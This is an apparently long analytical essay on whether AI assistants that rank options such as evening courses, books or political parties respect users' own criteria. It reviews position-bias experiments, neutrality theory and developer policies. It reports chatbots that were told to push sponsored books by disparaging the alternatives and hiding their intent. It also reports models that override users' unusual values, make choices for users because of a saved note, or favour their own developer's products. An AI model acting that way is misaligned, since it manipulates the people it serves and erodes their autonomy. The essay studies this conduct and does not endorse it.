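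If two courses are equally appealing and first place carries a bonus of 0.7 while second place carries none, people are about twice as likely to choose the first course, because exp(0.7) is about 2. That gives the first course 67% of choices and the second 33%. If the courses switch places, the one now listed first gets the 67%.

| List | First option's chance without the bonus | With a bonus of 0.7 |
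| --- | --- | --- |
| Two equally appealing options | 50% | 67% |
| Three equally appealing options | 33% | 50% |
| Ten equally appealing options | 10% | 18% |
| Two options, the first less appealing by 2 | 12% | 21% |
| Two options, the first less appealing by 5 | 0.7% | 1.3% |

A position bonus therefore changes the most choices when the options are close, and it does very little for an option hardly anybody wants. Unfortunately, the user's criteria are also least likely to settle the order when options are close.

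In the example of the three evening courses, weights based on the user's answers about price and travel time gave effective costs of £144 for the quiz, £150 for Greek and £161 for pottery. Suppose each extra pound lowers a course's appeal by 0.02. A bonus of 0.7 for being listed first is then worth £35, about twice the gap between the quiz and pottery, so whichever course comes first becomes the most likely choice. Moving pottery from last place to first raises its chance of being chosen from 20% to 43%.

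The model uses one number for the benefit of first place, so it doesn't separate the effects of effort, early stopping and inference. Each of these depends on the list. Scrolling past 20 hotels takes more effort than glancing at three courses, and people have more reason to trust some rankings than others. A bonus measured on one website may be quite wrong for another, or for a chatbot.

### Search results and ballots

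Fong and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Guan and Cutrell, which found that people tend to look at the top items first and rarely look at those near the bottom. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's eyes and mouse movements as they read chatbot answers and found that they pay more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest.

Reversing a list is a harder test because it puts the worst options first. In the 2000s, Bing Pan and colleagues gave a small group of students pages of Google results, some in their normal order and some reversed, and tracked their eye movements. The students looked more carefully at the reversed results, so they had noticed something was wrong. But they still tended to click near the top, even though the links there were less relevant, and they found what they were looking for less often. The researchers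 attributed this to trust in Google.

Position can also affect elections, where the stakes are higher. California uses a randomly drawn alphabet to order the names on its ballots, so a candidate's popularity doesn't affect their place. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai studied the state's elections from 1978 to 2002 and found that in general elections, being listed first clearly helped only minor-party candidates and candidates for non-partisan offices. In primaries, it helped candidates of every kind.

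This fits the choice model. In a general election, most voters have a strong reason to prefer one major party, and a small bonus from ballot position won't change their minds. In a primary, the candidates belong to the same party and voters may know little about them. Effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a ballot often has only a few names. The order also doesn't reflect merit. Some states rotate the names so that candidates share the advantage.

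*Can You Tell Me?* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that views shown prominently in web search results can also shift people's attitudes, particularly when they have no strong prior opinion and often without their noticing. A user who asks "What evening courses are there?" probably has no strong preference either, unlike someone who has wanted to read Homer since school.

### Position and persuasion in a chatbot

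Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect of position in conversations with an AI. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books people saw to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

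The search page showed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. For each search, the chatbot retrieved five books from the catalogue, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a swipeable carousel. In one version, the sponsored book came first, but the chatbot described all the books neutrally. In the others, the researchers also told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.

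| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top of the search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's carousel | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argues for the book | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argues for it, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argues for it but hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

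Position had a small effect. On the search page, people chose the first option at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance. In the neutral carousel, they chose it more often than expected by chance, which is good evidence that coming first there helped, but the difference between the carousel and the search page could easily have been luck.

The choice model gives a rough idea of how large the carousel effect was. If every participant had chosen from a single carousel of five equally appealing books, a share of 26.8% would imply a bonus of 0.38 for first place. With two equally appealing courses, that bonus would give the first a 59% share. The 95% confidence interval for the book share, 22.5% to 31.2%, corresponds to 54% to 64% for the first course. The same calculation for the chatbot that argued for the book gives 86%. These figures are only illustrations,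 because participants could see several carousels and had different tastes.

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded people. When free to argue openly, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, praised it more and tied it to the reader's tastes. They also added warnings to the other books or described them in a flat, perfunctory way. These ways of disparaging the alternatives had the strongest association with success. Because the chatbots chose their own techniques in each conversation, this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the randomly assigned versions.

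An assistant with opinions about evening courses may therefore be able to influence users much more through wording than through order. It could list the courses strictly by price and still promote Greek by describing Homer warmly and mentioning that quiz nights can be loud. Checking only the order would not reveal this, so the test of changing the assistant's values while keeping the user's request the same has to cover the descriptions too.

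A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They roughly doubled the detection score, but only to 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without treating the chatbot's arguments as part of the promotion. They didn't test a label on the neutral carousel, so telling people why a book comes first might work better when no chatbot is arguing for it.

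People hardly noticed position. In the carousel version, those who suspected a bias named the right books only 37.6% of the time. Position may be harder to notice than persuasion because readers can recognise gushing praise, but some book has to come first even if nobody is promoting it.

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. It may also mean that participants would have been about equally content with many of the books, like Sunstein's Mary, who is happy with whichever health plan she gets. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by 3.2 percentage points in the neutral carousel version and by about five in the versions with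 persuasion, but hardly changed on the search page.

### From books to other lists

If the carousel result held for evening courses, putting a course first would change about seven choices in 100, or 70,000 among a million users. The effect could plausibly be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Anyone interested can swipe through a carousel of five books in a few seconds. Position should matter more in a long answer that people don't finish, as it did for Expedia's hotels. Nothing in a carousel states that the first book is the best, but an assistant that numbers its suggestions or calls one its "top pick" encourages that inference. Voting advice tools that give half a page to the leading candidate encourage it even more strongly.

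On the other hand, the participants had little at stake. In every version, more than 60% preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, and people who care so little about a choice may be easier to sway than someone committing ten Tuesday evenings and £120. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, whereas an assistant that promoted courses it thought worthwhile would probably promote some the user already liked. Position does more for an appealing option than for one she would never consider.

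Being on the list may matter more than being first on it. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) tracked people from their conversations with AI assistants to the websites of 20 large retailers. Within a day of an answer that named a specific product, 2.07% of people visited that product's page, compared with 0.02% for the same people in earlier weeks. Whether the answer named one product or several made no detectable difference. Iannelli and Ai, who work for the company Scrunch AI, didn't control what the assistants recommended, so some people may have been about to visit the page anyway. They say the proper test would be to randomise which of several suitable products an assistant names.

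The order of information about a single option can matter too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans an AI summary of a product's reviews either before or after some of the reviews themselves. Whichever came first anchored people's opinion of the product. Reading the reviews second could still shift that opinion, but reading the summary second couldn't. So an assistant might influence a user by putting its own verdict on Greek before former students' comments, even if Greek stayed in third place.

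None of these experiments varies an option's position in an ordinary written list from a chatbot and records what people choose. The closest in design is *LLMAdBench* (2026), which keeps a user's question, the chatbot's answer and an advertisement the same, but places the advertisement before the answer, at its beginning, at its end or after it. It measures which version people prefer to read, not whether they buy the product.

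## Do today's assistants follow the criteria they are given?

The leading AI models of 2025 nearly always met a user's clearly stated requirements. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked AI agents to buy a product within a stated budget, in a stated colour or from a stated brand. Only one product met each requirement, and the newest models hardly ever chose a different one. An assistant that performs this well should have no trouble with a request for "evening courses under £130".

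When a user asks for "something cheap and not far away", the assistant has more to decide, and it can depart from her criteria even if it is meant to rank by them. The order in which it reads the courses may affect its ranking. It may also fill gaps in her request with its own preferences, or act on a note about her from an earlier conversation that she has forgotten.

### The order in which the assistant reads

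Before listing courses, an assistant usually has to read about them in a source that already puts them in some order, such as a college website. Allouah and colleagues tested whether such an order matters. They showed AI agents eight products in two rows of four, shuffled the positions, and randomly varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The prompt gave no criteria and told the agent to use its best judgment about what would suit a typical person. They used 500 such scenarios for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

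The researchers then fitted the same kind of choice model used above for people, in which a good position adds to an option's appeal.

| Model | Bonus for the top row | Odds of choice multiplied by | Best position | Worst position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.224 | 3.4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.045 | 2.8 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
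| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.344 | 1.4 | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

The last two columns apply the estimates to eight identical products, each of which would get 12.5% of choices if position made no difference. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 choosing, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by about 17%. The human readers in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment behaved as if first place carried a bonus of about 0.38, though a carousel of five books is a different setting.

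Telling the agents to ignore position didn't reduce its effect much. Also telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained. The effect persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list with no pictures, so page layout can't be the whole explanation. In that format, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

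The favoured position can also change between versions of a model. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products in the bottom row, while the official release tended to choose those in the top row. The same request could therefore have produced a different answer after the update, even though neither the user's wishes nor the products had changed.

Developers have since replaced all three models. On a later poster about the project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and again report position effects that differ between models. Those models have successors too, so the coefficients in the table shouldn't be read as estimates for current assistants.

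More recent evidence suggests that the problem depends partly on how much reasoning a model does before it replies. Many current models have a setting for this, called reasoning effort. Wadi and Ma ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different settings. A listing's position affected the final choice mainly at lower effort. The agents were also least likely to inspect listings in the middle of a page, a pattern that people don't show, and more effort weakened this pattern in every model that showed it. Wadi and Ma conclude that what a listing displays may matter more than where it is.

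That is encouraging for instrumental ranking, but more reasoning costs more and takes longer. A company may well use a low reasoning setting for an ordinary question, such as one about evening classes, and the user may not know which setting she got.

### Two products in two tabs

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with people. Each agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better product in its basket. The first set of pairs were ordinary products with similar prices and ratings. In the second set the researchers matched the ratings, and in the third they matched both ratings and prices. Thirty people chose between the ordinary pairs.

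The table shows how many percentage points more often a product was chosen when it was viewed first. A minus sign means that it was chosen more often when viewed second.

| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 (n.s.) | −5.1 (n.s.) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 (n.s.) | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 (n.s.) | −10.5 | −47.4 |
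| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| People | +4.0 (n.s.) | Not tested | Not tested |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, cheap model, chose the first product almost regardless of what it was. Most models had no significant order effect on ordinary pairs, but 13 of the 17 had one when the ratings matched, usually in favour of the product shown second. This fits the choice model's prediction for close options.

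Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models are more easily swayed than people, which is well supported for ratings but less clear for order. Having the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by at least 30 percentage points in most of the models, compared with 5 points in people. The 30 people saw only ordinary pairs, and on those pairs just four of the 17 models had a significant order effect. People might also have relied on order if the products had the same rating and price, but they weren't shown such pairs.

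This experiment and the mock shop both tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the shop, the models favoured the top row, but when they viewed closely matched products in tabs, all three favoured the one they saw last. The direction of the effect changes with how the options are presented, so a developer can't measure a model's position bias once and correct for it everywhere.

In all these experiments the agent picks one product rather than writing a list. If someone asked for a list, an assistant would presumably put its pick first. The order of courses on the college's website could then affect the user's choice, since she is also more likely to choose whatever comes first. If the college lists its courses alphabetically, ancient Greek gets an advantage that doesn't reflect anyone's judgment of the course.

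### Weights that the user didn't give

A user who asks for "a good mousepad" hasn't said how much a better rating is worth to her, so an agent that chooses for her has to decide how to weigh rating against price. In Allouah and colleagues' estimates, an extra 0.1 on a product's star rating made up for a price increase of about a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and two-thirds with GPT-4.1. If the same applied to a £120 Greek course, the extra 0.1 would be worth about £30, £40 or £80, depending on the assistant.

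The models bought different things when given the same request and the same products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular Fitbit in 45% of its attempts to buy a fitness watch, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. This shows that the user's request didn't determine the choice, but it doesn't show perfectionist ranking. The prompt asked the agents to guess what a typical person would like, which isn't a judgment of worth. Comparing models also isn't the test proposed earlier, in which only the assistant's views about worth change, because two models also differ in how they read a page and what they know about Fitbits.

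The agents sometimes chose a worse listing even when it made no difference how the user weighed price against ratings. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating, so anyone who cared about ratings would prefer it. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a different listing 28.7% of the time. When one listing was slightly cheaper instead, GPT-4.1 chose a different one about 9% of the time. These errors were less common when the gap in rating or price was bigger.

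Assistants could avoid some guesses by asking the user, but they seldom do. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 500 requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information. OpenAI's o3 model scored the answers on whether they asked for it. The average score was 12.8%, and twelve of the models scored under 10%. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score fell after almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues note, however, that an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer that rests on some assumptions.

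Whether an assumption does harm depends on how the assistant uses it. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) divides product advice into stages, from reading the request to ranking the candidates, and describes 19 ways it can go wrong. In a recurring one, the assistant treats an assumption as a requirement. Someone who mentions harsh winters hasn't said that her car must have all-wheel drive, and someone who would accept an SUV or a minivan hasn't asked for SUVs only. Similarly, an assistant might take "not far away" to mean "within half an hour" and drop Greek and the quiz. Pottery is then the only course left, and the user can't tell that her own words didn't exclude the others.

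Hallak and colleagues also checked whether models follow explicit requirements. They took 149 real requests for car advice that specified a type of transmission or which wheels the engine should drive. Seven models answered each request three times, which gave 3,129 answers. The researchers confirmed that the recommended car broke the requirement in 34 answers and met it in 356. They couldn't classify the other 2,739, often because the exact version of the car was unclear, so 34 is a minimum and can't be used to calculate an error rate. Half of the confirmed failures came from one small model, Mistral-14B, and none came from GPT-5 or Claude Opus.

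### When a preference works like a switch

An assistant can also take a stated preference too far. Cherep and colleagues gave six models short descriptions of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget", and had them repeat a choice between two products. When the description mentioned price, the models chose mostly by price and gave ratings little weight. When it mentioned high ratings, they did the reverse. A note that the user distrusted experts almost eliminated the influence of expert recommendations.

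This looks like obedience, but it turns a preference into a strict priority, and few people who mention a tight budget mean that.

The size of a difference also mattered little in a separate set of trials. Even when one product cost twice as much as the other, most of the tested models were only modestly more likely to choose the cheaper one. Cherep and colleagues describe the behaviour as nearly binary, with even small differences producing an effect. If assistants order lists this way, asking the user for careful weights may help less than hoped, since weights are only useful to an assistant that takes into account how much the options differ.

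### Leaning towards a particular product

When a user's criteria leave a gap, assistants sometimes appear to favor their own developer's products rather than guess at typical tastes. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, informally surveyed what models recommend in 161 product categories. When asked for a coding agent, Anthropic's models tended to recommend Claude Code and OpenAI's tended to recommend Codex, although some GPT models recommended Claude.

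The survey can't show what causes this pattern. A company might train its model to favour its own products, or the model might have seen more about them in training. A model can also prefer Codex without holding any view about worth. But whatever the cause, a user who asked for the best tool for her project would want to know about the pattern.

In 28 of the categories, every leading model in the survey had the same first choice. That could mean one product is best in each of those categories. It also gives some support to Koralus's worry that competing assistants may offer less variety than users would expect from the number of assistants. A user who asked a second assistant about one of those categories would learn less from the agreement than she might think.

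Sellers can influence the choice as well. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the AI buyer, without inventing features. In a quarter of the cases, this significantly raised the product's share of purchases, by as much as 23.6 percentage points. A "Sponsored" tag slightly reduced a product's chances when its position stayed the same, but an "Overall Pick" tag from the shop raised a 10% chance of being chosen to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. An assistant that relies on such a tag is in effect using the shop's ranking, and the user may never see the tag.

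### Notes from earlier conversations

Many assistants save notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. This could help with instrumental ranking, since a user who has said she can't climb stairs shouldn't have to repeat it. But a note about one topic can also affect answers about other topics.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 20 questions whose right answer depends on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. Five models answered each question twice under each condition. The saved notes varied between conditions, while the question and the facts about the user stayed the same. Two other AI models judged whether each answer picked an option without laying out the trade-off.

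| Model | Picked for the user when a note said she prefers short, simple answers |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% |

With neutral notes, the models did this in 0 to 3% of answers. Each figure is based on only 40 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase for the top two models is too large to be due to chance. Some models also saved a similar preference from a web page they had summarised, although the user had never expressed it, and then decided for her even more often.

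One parent asked whether to take a train or a flight to Edinburgh with two young children. Gemini recommended the train, saying, "It's better for your carbon footprint and usually easier with young children." The parent had asked for brevity at some point, but not for a ranking by carbon emissions. Gemini may have put emissions first because of a judgment that people ought to care about them, or because articles about trains often mention them. Either way, the answer leaves out considerations that might favor the flight, such as the length of the journey.

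A preference for short answers concerns how the assistant writes, but the models treated it as permission to choose for the user. A short answer can still contain a trade-off, as in "Greek is cheaper, pottery is nearer." The problem also occurs when the user asks directly. The saved note hardly affected GPT-6 Luna, but when the user asked it to keep things simple, it decided for her in 30% of its answers.

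Cahyono tried having the model first list the points the user must know, without seeing her profile, and then write a simple answer for her. In a harder version of the test, the model was given a request for simplicity and a note that the user was anxious and liked brevity. Listing the points first cut the share of answers that decided for her from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek, from 40% to 0% for Claude and from 35% to 5% for Gemini. An assistant preparing a list could likewise work out the trade-offs between the courses before it looks at how the user likes her answers.

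### Users with strange goals

None of the shopping experiments tests whether an assistant will serve a goal that it has reason to think worthless, which is where instrumental and perfectionist ranking differ most clearly. Sturgeon and colleagues come closest, with a test of what they call value manipulation. Simulated users state highly unconventional values, then ask for help with a decision in which those values conflict with an ordinary benefit such as money. One such value is a fondness for palindromic numbers. A user with this value might prefer a price of £121 to one of £120, because 121 reads the same backwards. An assistant scores well if it accepts this preference and badly if it steers the user towards saving the pound.

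The 20 models averaged 41.6%. Meta's models scored highest, at 56.2%, and Anthropic's lowest, at 23.3%, though Anthropic's did best on the benchmark as a whole. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at Anthropic.

It is hard to tell how much perfectionism this reveals. A model may steer someone towards the cheaper course because it treats palindromes as a silly thing to care about, or because it treats her request as a possible joke. Sturgeon and colleagues read through the answers themselves and thought the models generally accepted the strange values, which is hard to reconcile with an average score of 41.6%. The scores came from o3, which agreed only moderately with human raters across the whole benchmark. Still, the large gap between Meta and Anthropic suggests that how readily an assistant serves an odd goal depends a good deal on who trained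 it.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Political advice offers a more realistic test, because chatbots can be compared with voting advice applications. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of invented voters, each of whom matched a particular party, and asked which party each voter should choose. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases. Some parties hardly ever came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

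The two favoured parties are far apart politically, so a simple bias to the left or right can't explain the result. The chatbots seem to have identified roughly which side a voter was on and then named the best-known party on that side. The voting tools described earlier also rank different parties first, but their differences come from formulas that people can inspect and rerun. A chatbot has no published formula for choosing a party, so voters can't find out which of their answers counted.

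### What developers say they intend

The experiments measure how assistants behave, which may differ from what the companies intended. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI says an assistant must never steer users to pursue its own agenda. It says that selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints can be forms of steering. An assistant would break this rule if it moved Greek to the top of the list because it favoured Homer and didn't tell the user.

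An assistant that moves Greek up a list because it read about Greek first has no agenda. Most of the departures from users' criteria measured so far look more like this than like an assistant acting on its own opinions. A developer can therefore keep a model's opinions out of its lists and still have a model that doesn't rank by the user's criteria.

When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it also said that product results were unsponsored and ranked purely by relevance to the user. If the user hasn't said how much each criterion matters, though, the model has to decide that itself to judge relevance. OpenAI added that when several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT may consider whether the user can buy it without leaving the chat. This criterion is convenient for the user, but it also benefits OpenAI, which earned a fee on those purchases. As with the Greek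 school's commission, removing the fee would show whether the fee or the user's convenience determines the order, but only OpenAI can remove it.

In January 2026, as it prepared to test advertising in ChatGPT, OpenAI said that advertisements would be labelled and kept separate from answers, and would not influence them. Models penalised sponsored products in the mock shop, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI will keep its promise, because the advertisements were the shop's and not the developer's.

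Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more explicit about autonomy. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could add up. Both aims favour instrumental ranking. But Anthropic also asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. This seems to let Claude remind the user who asks for quiz classes that they had resolved to learn a language, but not put Greek at the top of the list.

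Anthropic's low score for value manipulation can't show whether Claude meets this standard, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested models released before the document. Researchers could easily repeat the test, and could adapt it to lists by asking a current model to rank several options for the lover of palindromes and checking whether £121 comes before £120.

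## Do position effects turn instrumental ranking into value promotion?

An assistant that sorts evening courses by price gives the cheapest one an advantage it wouldn't have lower in the list. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, described the same situation in a company cafeteria. The director discovers that the order of the dishes affects what customers take. She has to put them in some order, so she will influence her customers whichever order she chooses.

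### Five policies for a cafeteria

Kelly, in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, quotes a later version of the example, in which the director, Carolyn, runs the cafeterias of a large city's schools. Her friends and coworkers suggest five policies:

1. Choose the order that leaves the students best off overall.
2. Choose an order at random.
3. Try to get the students to take what they would have chosen on their own.
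4. Favour the suppliers who offer the largest bribes.
5. Make as much profit as possible.

An order that is random, bought with a bribe or chosen for profit belongs to neither kind of ranking. An order chosen for profit will still partly follow the students' tastes, because the students are the buyers.

Leaving the students best off only loosely resembles ranking by worth. In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein wanted "better off" measured as objectively as possible, which leaves room for a standard the students reject. Under their later phrase, "as judged by themselves", the policy is much closer to instrumental ranking. If a student wants to be healthier, putting the salad first serves her own goal.

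Even an objective standard of welfare needn't be perfectionist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a life that goes well for the person living it from an excellent life, which may require her to sacrifice some of her own well-being for other people or other goods. Perfectionism covers both kinds of life. A perfectionist assistant could therefore rank Greek first for a user it expected to be miserable there, if it thought the scholarship worth the misery. Carolyn couldn't make a similar trade-off if her policy were to leave the students best off.

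Giving the students what they would have chosen on their own differs from instrumental ranking because it follows their choices rather than their goals. Suppose a student tells Carolyn she wants to eat less fat but takes chips whenever she sees them. This policy would put chips first for her, while an instrumental ranking would put the salad first.

The policy is also hard to carry out, because what the students choose depends on the order. Thaler and Sunstein admit that this circularity can defeat any attempt to copy people's choices, though they think copying works where most people would choose the same thing from any starting point. They also suggest looking at how many people opt out afterwards. In one study they cite, automatic enrolment in a retirement savings plan raised initial participation from 49% to 86%, and they report that few employees enrolled this way leave. For a list,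 the equivalent would be counting how many users go past the first suggestion. But if users stop at the first suggestion because it is first, a low count is poor evidence that the order suits them.

Carolyn has one serving line for all the students and has to guess what they want. An assistant makes a list for one person, who has usually told it something about her goals and can tell it more. So the assistant can do instrumental ranking where Carolyn could only imitate it.

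### The argument from position

The cafeteria suggests an argument against anyone who thinks that instrumental ranking keeps values other than the user's out of her choice:

1. People are more likely to choose an option if it comes first.
2. The assistant knows this.
3. Knowingly making people more likely to choose an option is promoting it.
4. So every ordering promotes some value.

The claim about people's choices is true on average in most settings researchers have studied, but not for every user and every list. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, imagines Maryanne, a longtime vegetarian who is unlikely to order a steak however the restaurant arranges its menu. But when she reads a list of unfamiliar vegetarian dishes at a Chinese restaurant, she forms her preferences as she reads, and a different typeface might lead her to different ones.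 Position matters most to people who are forming their preferences in this way.

"More likely" also needs a comparison. Every option on a list has a position, so an order can be compared only with other orders, not with a list that has no position effects. The other courses lose whatever one course gains by coming first.

It is less clear that the assistant knows about the effect. A language model may be able to state that people favour the top of a list without using that knowledge when it sorts three courses by price. But the companies that build assistants can read the research, and the argument applies equally well to them. They can learn the direction of the effect but not its size, because none of the experiments described earlier measured it in an ordinary written list from a chatbot.

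The step from making a choice more likely to promoting it is the weakest, because "promote" can mean either making something more successful or trying to. A librarian who shelves novels by author knows that people who start at the first shelf will see Achebe before Zola. She probably gets Achebe a few more readers, but she isn't trying to. The premise is true more or less by definition on the first meaning but false on the second, because someone can know that an effect will occur without trying to produce it.

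The conclusion also moves from options to values without an explanation. If Greek comes first because it is cheap, the list could be promoting thrift, the reason for the order, or classical learning, which the user will spend her evenings on. And some lists contain no rival values to promote, such as a list of identical light bulbs sorted by price.

A more modest claim still holds. If options embody different values and the user has no firm preference between them, any order will make the user more likely to choose some of those values than another order would. Whether that is objectionable depends on the kind of neutrality one expects from an assistant.

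### Neutral effects, aims and reasons

Political philosophers have argued for decades about what it means for a state to be neutral between conceptions of the good, which are people's ideas of what makes a life worth living. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, starts from a simple scheme in which a state has certain intentions, adopts a policy, and can expect the policy to have certain effects. Four standards of neutrality then look at different parts of the scheme:

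- **Neutrality of effects.** A state breaks this standard if its policy makes a conception of the good more or less successful, compared with a suitable baseline, and it does nothing to produce the same effect for rival conceptions.
- **Neutrality of aim.** A state breaks this standard if it adopts a policy in order to make a particular conception more or less successful.
- **Neutrality of justification.** A state breaks this standard if its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about how valuable a particular conception is.
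- **Neutrality of treatment.** A state breaks this standard if its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others. This is Patten's own proposal.

The standards are easy to apply to an evening course, even though it is much less than a whole conception of the good. The table applies them to four lists that all put Greek first, assuming that position affects choice.

| Why Greek comes first | Effects | Aim | Justification | Treatment |
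| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is the cheapest course with places left, and the user asked for the cheapest first | Breaks | Meets | Meets | Meets, if the rule is what counts |
| The list is alphabetical | Breaks | Meets | Meets | Meets, if the rule is what counts |
| The college wants to fill its Greek class | Breaks | Breaks | Meets | Breaks |
| The assistant thinks Homer is the best use of an evening | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

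The argument from position succeeds if neutrality means neutrality of effects. Patten thinks that hardly any policy could meet this standard, even those liberals are proud of. Freedom of religion and association makes it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive than it would be under a system that locked people into them. A fair distribution of money makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals don't think they owe anyone compensation for this. Similarly, if every possible order of options breaks the standard, breaking it is no reason to object to any particular order.

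But some orders have larger effects than others. Patten distinguishes two kinds of success for a conception of the good: how many people follow it and how easy it is to follow. With three courses on a screen, the order may change how many people take Greek, but it hardly changes how easy Greek is to take. Listing Greek last among 2,000 courses affects both, because users who never find it can't take it.

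Under neutrality of aim, the argument fails for an assistant that sorts by price because the user asked it to, but succeeds for the college that wants to fill its class. Under neutrality of justification, the argument succeeds only when someone other than the user determines the order by their own judgment of worth, which is also what makes a ranking perfectionist. An assistant could violate neutrality of justification without violating neutrality of aim if it listed Greek first as a mark of respect and didn't care whether anyone enrolled.

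According to De Vries (2020), neutrality of justification is still the form of neutrality philosophers most widely advocate. Its supporters would say a government shouldn't act on the belief that athletic excellence is better than drinking beer and watching football. Even if the belief is true, some people with acceptable views of the good couldn't recognise its truth on reflection. A purely instrumental ranking therefore meets the most widely supported standard.

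Meeting it may not be enough. Patten imagines legislators who establish a state church without knowing whether its teachings are true. They do it because linking the state to the majority's religion will make the state's authority more acceptable. Neither their aim nor their reason involves a judgment about the religion's value, but they have plainly favoured one religion. An assistant might likewise start every list with the most popular pastime because users accept such lists without argument. It would have no opinion about worth, but people with unusual interests would still find theirs further down.

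In *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, Tahzib (2019) treats state neutrality as a pluralist notion that concerns consequences, among other things. If that is right, the effects of the order of options still matter even when the reasons for it are unobjectionable.

### Equal treatment in a list

Patten's own standard compares what a state puts in rather than the results. A philanthropist with two worthy projects could give each the same amount of money, or could divide the money to make their success as equal as possible. Only the equal grants are neutral treatment. In another example, a town lets any group sign up to use a field for the team sport of its choice. Many people want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never get a game together. The town has still accommodated both sports equally, because it gave them the same rights.

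It isn't obvious what counts as the input in a list. If the input is each course's position, no list can treat courses equally, because only one can come first. Any list would then resemble Patten's example of a state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25%. But if the input is the rule that produces the order, a list sorted by price treats all courses alike, as the town treats all sports.

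The second reading seems closer to Patten's view. He counts the market as equal accommodation, even though people with expensive tastes do badly in it, because its rules show no preference for things that only some people value. A rule can apply to every course and still show such a preference, as "sort by quantity of Homer" does. The assistant can explain that it sorted by price because the user asked it to.

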